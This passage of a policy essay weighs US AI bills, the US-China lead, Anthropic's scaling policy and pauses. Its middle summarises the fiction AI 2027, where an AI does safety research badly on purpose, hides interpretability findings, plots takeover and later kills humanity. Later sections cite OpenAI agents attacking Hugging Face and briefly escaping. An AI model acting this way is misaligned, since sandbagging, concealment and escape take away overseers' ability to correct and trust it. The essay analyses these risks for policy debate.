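| SAFE AI Act | Government tests and safety standards, with tests before internal use as well | Government can block a model and limit how fast abilities grow |
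| American AI Security Act | Review by the National Security Agency (NSA) for 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No review | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

The FRONTIER Act would delay companies least. The July version gave the regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules, including rules for licensing outside evaluators, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. The new version would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, but would not limit that use.

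Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act could delay releases much more, because a company would need a licence before releasing an advanced model. The delay would depend on how quickly the regulator worked. Schiff had written in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas, and that the law should require them everywhere (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Hashim and colleagues consider his licensing system close to what the administration already does informally.

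The American AI Security Act gives the clearest figure for a delay, a two-month NSA review before a model's release. Work would continue during the review, because only the finished model would be held up, and Chinese companies would also have to wait before they could train on the model's answers. The lead would therefore shrink by much less than two months, which is between a fifth and a third of a lead of six to nine months. The company would still lose sales. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

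Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the act might not have applied to that attack. It covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company already offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

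Only the SAFE AI Act would deliberately slow development. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the resources they put into building them. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Testing models before internal use matters for automated research too, because companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before such use. The SAFE AI Act's limits could last longer and reduce the lead far more.

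The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, emphasise its safeguards more than its effect on speed. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

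Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

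Even if the SAFE AI Act passed early in 2027, most of it would not take effect until 18 months later, a few months before Trump leaves office. Until then, his Commerce Secretary would have the emergency power to halt a model. After that, CAISI would be allowed to limit the speed of development, but an administration that wanted to stay as far ahead as possible could choose not to.

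## Anthropic's argument for getting further ahead first

The Trump administration resists strict safety rules because they might cause the United States to lose its lead. Some people who worry about losing control of AI also want a larger lead, because they think only a country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a two-year lead over China would leave time to get safety right, but a two-month lead would not. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it when the danger was greatest, for example to put extra work into alignment.

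Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives a longer version of the argument. It appeared four months before Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

### The two scenarios

Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" and describes two ways the world might look by then.

In the first scenario, the US government has stopped China from smuggling chips, renting overseas data centres and distilling American models. American models are 12–24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the abilities of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. The delay gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules for AI.

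In the second scenario, the US government has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are "only a few months behind" American ones, but China puts them to use faster, hacks American infrastructure with them and sells cheap AI services across the developing world. Anthropic calls this "neck-and-neck" despite the American lead. Most estimates put the gap at about the same size today, so Anthropic considers the present lead too small.

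### The argument in steps

The argument has seven premises.

1. AI that can transform economies and armies will probably exist by 2028.
2. A government can put a new AI ability to military use within weeks.
3. It would be much worse for the Chinese Communist Party to have the best AI than for democracies to have it.
4. In a close race, companies skip precautions and governments hesitate to require them.
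5. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12–24 months.
6. A large lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety.
7. The United States would use part of the lead to be more careful.

Anthropic states all of these except the last, which it only implies. Without the last, the argument supports getting ahead but has little to do with caution.

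There is good evidence that a shortage of chips holds China back. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at a Beijing conference blamed limited computing capacity and American controls for China's lag. Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%.

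It is less clear that the lead could reach 12–24 months. Anthropic cites a study's projection that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. At the Institute for Progress's rate, that ratio would give a lead of about 11 months. The institute estimated 13 months without distillation, and ChinaTalk puts the lead at 13–14 months if China could not follow American companies at all. A 24-month lead would require a compute ratio of about 170 to 1. Anthropic's policies could therefore produce a 12-month lead if they worked almost perfectly, but 24 months would require something more. Anthropic expects AI-run research to multiply the advantage in compute, but faster progress can also shrink a lead measured in months.

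Anthropic cites the safety record of Chinese laboratories as evidence that close races are dangerous. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by last year. When government testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions against misuse, but they are no evidence that a closer race makes anyone less careful. The race models support that claim if their assumptions hold, but the experimental evidence for it is weak.

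Anthropic asserts, without argument, that China will cooperate more if it is further behind. But in Stafford and Trager's model, too wide a lead can prevent a bargain.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's own conduct is a useful test of whether a developer with a lead would use it for caution. In 2023 the company adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that early versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The pledge did not depend on how far ahead Anthropic was.

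Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made it depend on exactly that. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay its work if three things are true:

- It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model. The working test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one.
- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.
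- It cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

The delay lasts until Anthropic can make that argument or no longer believes it has a "significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, a separate clause commits Anthropic to matching those measures.

This is a written promise to use a lead for caution, which the American government has not made. But the policy does not define "significant", in months or otherwise. The promise is also weakest when the race is close. If Anthropic and a careless rival were both about to build such a model, neither clause would require Anthropic to wait. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

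Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company's pause might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) also argued in its announcement that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger level, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, alone. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

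Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the company abandoned several commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside the company, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily come to think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on his post granted that one early description of such policies never explicitly promised a unilateral pause, but found it strange to read into it an unwritten exception for when other companies kept going.

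Karnofsky is right about the text. But Anthropic's rivals and the government learned that the company would rewrite its firmest pledge when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. The current pledge is just as easy to change, since the chief executive and one other officer can propose a revision and the board can approve it after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company.

The episode is stronger evidence that close races are dangerous than anything in the "2028" paper, because a company founded to be careful loosened its rules and cited competition as a reason. But every competitor counts under the policy, so a larger lead over China does little for a company whose closest rivals are American, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Amodei says the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, according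 to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic has slowed down anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no accident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

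Amodei made a larger claim about the Mythos model, which Anthropic held back from February to June. He wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Only the training delay counts as pacing, because Mythos was already finished when Anthropic held it back. That delay equals between an eighth and a quarter of a 6–12 month lead, if Anthropic's models set the American frontier.

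*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter from Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original training date or can check the new one. It notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", and released two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. It still accepts that the delay happened, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay.

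In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, Anthropic's conduct is better than its policy. This also weakens the argument that a large lead has to come first, because Anthropic gave up six weeks while competitors were level or close behind. A company with a small lead can evidently be a little cautious. Whether it could also delay for six months is unclear, since no company has tried.

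### Ding's objections to the deadline

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions Anthropic's premises about time. He jokes that transformative AI is always two years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026–2027, and sixteen months later Anthropic's date was 2028.

Ding also doubts that governments could put it to use in weeks. His research on more than ten earlier technologies found that they took decades to spread, and that electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers that had AI write all its code for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. He also doesn't expect China to be especially quick, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

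The drawbacks of chip controls grow with time, so it matters how soon AI transforms military power. If that takes ten years or more, China has longer to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have achieved little by then.

One of Ding's readers replied that Ding hardly considers recursive self-improvement. The criticism is fair, and a forecast that slips by a year or two could still be roughly right. Ding's historical account is also a poor guide to hacking, where a government can use a new ability without reorganising an army. With Mythos, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker with the same model could have looked for the same bugs. Anthropic's premise about weeks is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for most of the military.

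If Ding is right about slow adoption, small gaps in AI matter as little as York thought they did in the 1950s. A country would then give up less by using its lead for caution, and extending that lead would be less urgent.

Ding is less convincing when he doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. He cites a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that adding teams can sometimes reduce risk. But that finding is about the number of teams, and in the same model a larger lead lets the leading team be more careful. He has a better point about cooperation. If Anthropic wants China's help with safety, tighter chip controls will make that help harder to get, especially if the two countries later want to use the chips to verify an agreement.

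He also objects that Anthropic offers only two scenarios. The most relevant scenario it omits is one where America is far ahead but its companies keep racing one another.

### Why no lead may be large enough

Nobody Qian spoke to in Washington could say how far ahead was far enough, which suggests that this missing scenario is quite likely. Qian thinks the difficulty is psychological, because people keep finding other measures on which China seems to be winning, such as engineers, electricity or data.

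Qian argues that these advantages would make little difference during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train largely on the same Western internet. If each new worry raises the lead Americans think they need, the argument for getting ahead first will always count against slowing down.

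Others think the worry is justified. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile" in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. This suggests that Chinese models can get close to the top without staying there.

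Trump has given the clearest support for Qian's view. In September he claimed that the United States had a one-year lead, which is the bottom of Anthropic's target range and is supposed to make caution possible, but he still refused to slow down.

The "2028" paper has the same problem. In its good scenario the lead is large and still growing, so nobody has used any of it for caution. Anthropic also describes the contest as having no finish line, so the United States never reaches a point where it has won and can relax. Amodei wants companies to slow down, but in his September essay he still wanted the lead over autocracies to be "as large as possible".

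A lead also gives companies and officials reasons to keep it. The leading companies earn more because of it, officials come to rely on it for security, and both can say that giving it up would waste years of effort. A defender of Anthropic could reply that a country must have a lead before it can use it for caution, and that it is reasonable to get the lead first and debate its use later. This reply would be more persuasive if there were a set date for that debate.

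### Anthropic's commercial interest

The state-run China Daily called Amodei's pacing proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Ding adds that many of the experts who could have criticised the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

The charge fits the May paper better than the pacing proposal. In the paper, Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and help for American AI exports. Each of these would probably bring it business, and none would make it slow down. By contrast, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November would delay Anthropic, though it would delay its American rivals equally.

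Anthropic's interest in a larger US lead doesn't make its claims false, and Chinese executives agree with the company about the shortage of chips. That interest matters most for the premise that the United States would use a larger lead for caution, because the premise has no evidence behind it and Anthropic gains from the lead either way.

### What a credible commitment would contain

A promise to get ahead now and be careful later is credible only if outsiders can tell when the time to be careful has come. Such a promise would need a stated threshold, a date and someone able to enforce it. No existing promise or proposal has all three.

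| Promise or proposal | Threshold | Date | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "2028" paper | 12–24 months, as a lead to gain | 2028 for gaining it, none for spending it | Nobody |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | A "significant lead", undefined | None | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | None | January, but Anthropic can extend it | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | A significantly more powerful model | 60–90 days for each such model | A government agency, if Congress agrees |

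The waiting period comes closest, but it would apply whatever the size of the lead. To illustrate with invented numbers, a law that tied caution to the lead might require developers to cut the compute they put into research if American models were on average more than nine months ahead over a year. The cut would last until the lead fell to six months.

Congress would have to choose the tests in advance. Otherwise, anyone who opposed slowing down could pick the measure on which China looked closest. China would have a reason to hide its best models, so that the United States would overestimate its lead and slow down too much. The tests would also have to cover models that American companies use only internally.

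The date would prevent the first stage from lasting forever. For example, the government could be required to slow development by the start of 2028 or explain publicly why the lead was still too small. Even if it gave a bad reason, critics would have a specific number to dispute.

Enforcement is the hardest part. Amodei suggests that a federal AI standards body could decide when a pause is warranted. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could switch it off. A narrow rule with a published threshold would partly answer this objection by leaving officials less to decide. The rule would also have to require them to act, because if it only allowed a slowdown, a president who thought no lead was large enough would never order it.

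## How the months of a lead would be spent

If a law made the leading country slow down, its developers would still have to decide how to use the time. A delay makes AI safer only if people use it to find and fix problems, or prepare defences, that they would not have got to on a faster schedule. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction, gives the most detailed account of how this might go. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. The company hands its research over to AI systems, finds signs that it cannot trust them, and has to choose between keeping its two-month lead over China and using it for caution.

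The story splits at that point into two endings, and neither is evidence of what would happen. Its writers, who include a former OpenAI researcher and Scott Alexander, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they call predicting events in such detail impossible. They wrote the racing ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave people in control, so the slowdown works partly because they were looking for a way to make it work. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't offer either ending as a plan.

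### The vote over Agent-4

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. OpenBrain wanted the model to follow written principles, including honesty, but Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks.

Researchers then find that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, which suggests that the model has been doing that work badly on purpose. Tools for reading its internal activity also pick up signs of deception and takeover plans. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its weaker predecessor while the team investigates.

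Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese project, DeepCent, is just two months behind. They argue that slowing down would lose the lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent or negotiated a last-minute treaty. A committee of company and government officials votes six to four in favor of slowing down in one ending, and six to four against it in the other.

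### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside specialists, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. The specialists separately question earlier, frozen copies of Agent-4 about its research. The copies contradict each other, and the specialists work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading a model's internal workings but had hidden the solution so that it could make the next model serve its own goals. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

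The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can follow. This makes it much less capable, speeding up AI research 20 times, compared with the 70 times Agent-4 could reach. It is still misaligned, but it cannot plot much without someone noticing. Researchers use it to test different training methods, reading its reasoning each time to see which principles it has absorbed. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, they have Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning is also easy to read.

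DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain by December. It was moving at about half OpenBrain's speed in August, so it should have needed about four months to cover what OpenBrain covered in two. But OpenBrain has slowed down, and it spent October training a worse model than the one it had in September.

The president uses emergency powers to close the frontier projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. With this compute, OpenBrain is ahead again by February. Its model speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's. This resembles Parrack's proposal to spend compute, rather than months of lead, on caution. Closing the other projects also removes OpenBrain's domestic rivals, which would otherwise have limited how careful it could be.

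The extra caution is short-lived. In April OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best people in every field. Some of OpenBrain's researchers beg for more time to check it, but DeepCent is close behind, so the company carries on. People stay in control in this ending, but control rests with a committee of roughly 10 to 20 executives and officials.

### The racing ending

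If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain adjusts the written principles and retrains Agent-4 slightly. This removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests, and OpenBrain starts using it in November.

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain when China's leader, frightened of both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he refuses the treaty. Over the next two years the American and Chinese systems gain control of both countries' armies and industry, and in 2030 their jointly designed successor kills humanity with biological weapons.

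In this ending the lead has grown by half, which has made the president less willing to stop. Qian found a milder form of the same attitude in Washington.

### What three months would have to achieve

The slowdown ending depends on several pieces of luck. Agent-4 leaves traces that researchers can find before it is able to hide them. A model that reasons in plain English is good enough to do useful research. OpenBrain succeeds within months with the first method it backs heavily. If any of these had gone differently, OpenBrain could have lost its two-month lead and still had no model it could trust.

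*AI 2027* also gives OpenBrain an unusually comfortable lead over its American rivals, which start three to nine months behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops that assumption, because several companies were competing for first place by early 2026. In the newer scenario, two American companies trail OpenBrain by only a month going into 2027. If a company with a one-month lead paused alone for three months, it could expect to fall to third place in its own country, whatever happened in China.

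### Plans A to D

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, ranked scenarios by how hard the world tries to make AI safe. They range from Plan A, a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, to Plan D, which is close to the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his tentative estimates of the risk that AI systems take over: about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A.

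The AI Futures Project, the group behind the OpenBrain story, uses similar letters for the plans in its own recommendations. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists Plan B, which would hold China back by sabotage; Plan C, which would spend a national or company lead on safety; and Plan S, which would stop development indefinitely. The plans below differ most in the time they allow.

| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time given up | What the time is for |
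|---|---|---|---|
| A | The American and Chinese governments | About ten years | Solving alignment while AI is roughly as capable as people, and spreading its benefits |
| C | A responsible company in the lead | Several months | Making AI systems safe enough to take over much of the remaining work |
| D | A few people inside each company | Little or none | Whatever precautions they can get adopted during a race |

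The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed version of Plan A. It is a recommendation written as a story, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Companies in several countries would keep making their models more capable, but slowly and under a deal that each side could verify.

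In their introduction to an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say the decade would be spent solving alignment, sharing out the power that AI brings and keeping the process reversible. They add that economic growth would still roughly double every year. If that forecast is right, a country that followed the plan would develop AI more slowly but still prosper.

The United States could not carry out Plan A by using its lead alone. The plan's ten years are more than ten times the lead that most published estimates give it, so China would have to slow down too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) treats a joint regulatory system with China as the part everything else depends on. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would get that far. The plan assumes that by 2028 leaders will believe in a race to superintelligence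 and see AI and China as one problem. The commenter thought that leaders who believed this would be more likely to take over the companies than to regulate them. The slowdown ending of the earlier story includes a partial move toward such a takeover.

Plan C needs much less agreement. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company that is prepared to slow down for several months. The draft includes a "handoff" phase, in which people leave much of the work to AI systems. The company could not expect to finish all the safety research itself, so it would have to spend those months making the AI systems trustworthy. By its own account, the draft is very rough and closer to internal notes than a finished plan. Plan C is still the closest of these plans to what Anthropic's scaling policy promises. Both depend on whether a company thinks its lead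 is big enough, and neither defines what that means.

### How much a month is worth

Greenblatt's two figures imply that Plan A would remove about 84% of the risk in Plan D, but they don't show how much of that reduction comes from the extra time. Under Plan A, governments would also force every developer to take precautions that most skip today, and some of those precautions would help even if nobody slowed down. The *Political will* essay makes this point about companies' best practices, most of which are old, basic ideas. Companies have been slow to adopt them because of competition, so an extra year would achieve little unless someone made companies use it to adopt them.

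A rough calculation shows how much depends on the value of a month. It assumes, generously, that ten extra years produced the whole reduction in risk, and that each month removed the same proportion of the remaining risk.

1. Reducing the risk from 45% to 7% over 120 months means removing about 1.5% of the remaining risk each month.
2. A delay of three months would lower the risk from 45% to about 43%.
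3. If AI systems could do safety research 20 times as fast as people, three months would be worth five years, and the risk would fall to about 18%.

The difference between these two results explains much of the disagreement over short pauses, though neither result is a forecast. Someone who expects people to do most of the safety research will think a lead of six to nine months achieves very little, and will want either a treaty or no slowdown at all. But it is reasonable to think a few months at the right moment matter a great deal if one expects AI systems to do most of that research.

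A weakness of the second view is that the AI systems that could do the research fastest are also the ones people trust least. In the OpenBrain story, Agent-4 is supposed to work on safety but secretly holds the work back. If a company cannot tell good safety research from bad, doing it 20 times as fast produces more research that it cannot rely on. A slower model whose reasoning people can check may be more useful, which is why OpenBrain gives up so much speed for Safer-1.

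Some of the work also cannot go faster with better AI. Governments need time to negotiate and pass laws, and companies need time to hire people and secure their buildings. Plan A allows years for this, while a three-month pause would end before most legislatures had held a hearing.

### The delays of 2026

Real developers have delayed their work by weeks. The closest real event to the fictional discovery about Agent-4 was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's researchers had stronger evidence than the researchers in the story, because the agents had already done something they were not allowed to do. Most of the delays that Parrack counts at OpenAI happened because things went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how much time a company would give up before anything went wrong.

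Anthropic's six-week training delay is a better example of a lead used deliberately. Of its two aims, better protection against theft is more plausible than better alignment. A company knows many ways to make a model harder to steal and mainly needs time to implement them. But nobody knows a reliable way to align a much more capable model, so six weeks might produce a real improvement or only a model that does better on the available tests, much as OpenBrain's quick fixes in the racing ending made the warning signs go away.

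The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of its value. To judge a pause, outsiders would need to know what the company found, what it changed and whether the same problem came back in conditions the company had not prepared for. Without that information, they could not tell whether a six-week pause was used for a thorough repair or the product was just late.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter, but it comes at a better point, before internal use. In the story, the danger comes from a model that OpenBrain has never released, and a check before internal use would have caught it earlier than any check before release. Two weeks might not be enough for such a check. A company moving at OpenBrain's September 2027 speed would also give up about two years of ordinary progress in AI methods by waiting that long, so it would be most tempted to skip the wait when the wait was most needed.

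### Whether safety work needs the newest models

People who oppose pauses often argue that safety researchers learn most from the newest models. On this view, a developer that pauses early spends its lead studying systems too weak to show the problems that matter, and has less time left to deal with them when they appear.

The OpenBrain story partly supports them. Its researchers question Agent-4 to learn how it deceived them, which they could not have learned from an earlier model that behaved differently. They also need Safer-1, a very capable system, to find a training method that works. If OpenBrain had stopped two years earlier, it would have had neither model.

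But this is mainly an argument about when to pause. A developer can build a model, stop making it more capable, and study it for as long as the developer's lead allows. Plan A relies on doing this for years. One of the plan's authors said in a discussion of *AI 2040* that people would have a huge amount of time with roughly human-level AI systems, whereas Plan C assumes far less. The same author conceded that, even with all that time, AI systems might not by default become wise enough to be trusted with the hardest questions.

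Waiting until the model exists is also risky, because the developer has a dangerous system on its computers while still working out how dangerous it is. A rival could steal the model, or the model could escape, as OpenAI's agents briefly did. The sensible order is to spend some of the lead early on security and monitoring, which don't depend on the newest model, and keep most of it for when AI can do much of the research but people can still check the results. A government that followed this advice would need to know roughly when that point had arrived and still have some of its lead left.

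## The September 2026 proposal to slow down, and what it would cost the United States

By September 2026 Amodei believed this point had arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he explains that he would not have slowed down sooner because models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone in 2023, when campaigners asked for a pause. He compares studying the alignment of those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

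He was alarmed that AI had been progressing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, although it did little damage. He thinks that within 6–12 months, a swarm of more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

### The three steps

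Amodei's plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its employees have. The evaluators check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. They would need an exemption from competition law, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains.
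3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

The evaluators would let competitors and governments check whether a company was keeping its promises, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Without such checks, no company could safely trust a rival to hold back.

In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

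### An extra year from a lead of months

Amodei hopes that slowing down would give developers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants developers to use that time for alignment, research into what happens inside models, longer testing and improving their own operations.

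In a passage that Qian quotes, he also writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

Most estimates put the American lead at six to nine months, so under Amodei's rule the democracies could not gain a full extra year by themselves. For that, either they would have to widen the lead first, which is one reason he wants tighter chip controls, or China would have to slow down too. David Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from a lead of that size. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that "every month counts".

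Slowing down could also delay medical advances, a harm unrelated to China. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is right, some people would die because of the delay. Pacing would do less of this harm than a pause, because companies could keep putting existing models to use.

### How the industry and researchers responded

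In July, employees of AI companies had already published an open letter in favour of pacing. Within two days of the essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei, but their support was fairly limited. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman agreed with pacing and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

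Even the evaluators have had less access than the companies promised. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let them in but have not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei does not go far enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

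Fist, Khan and colleagues would wait. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they propose that the government decide in advance how much automation of AI research is dangerous. If companies passed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. Their approach preserves the lead until the danger is clearer, but it works only if the government can see what companies are doing internally.

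It is also unclear how anyone could tell whether the industry had slowed down. In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of the proposal, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

### A nine-month lead at half speed

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on what China does in the meantime. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States is nine months ahead, that both countries normally progress at the same speed, and that American research then runs at half speed for a year. American companies make six months of progress. If China keeps its speed, it makes 12 months of progress, and the lead falls to three months. If China slows by a quarter, it makes nine months of progress, and the lead falls to six months.

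However, a year at half speed delays the next dangerous model by only six months. American companies would have to run at half speed for two years to gain one extra year, and for four years to gain two. The table shows the position the United States would then be in.

| China's speed | After 1 year (6 months gained) | After 2 years (1 year gained) | After 4 years (2 years gained) |
|---|---|---|---|
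| Unchanged | 3 months ahead | 3 months behind | 15 months behind |
| Slower by a quarter | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| Slower by half | 9 months ahead | 9 months ahead | 9 months ahead |

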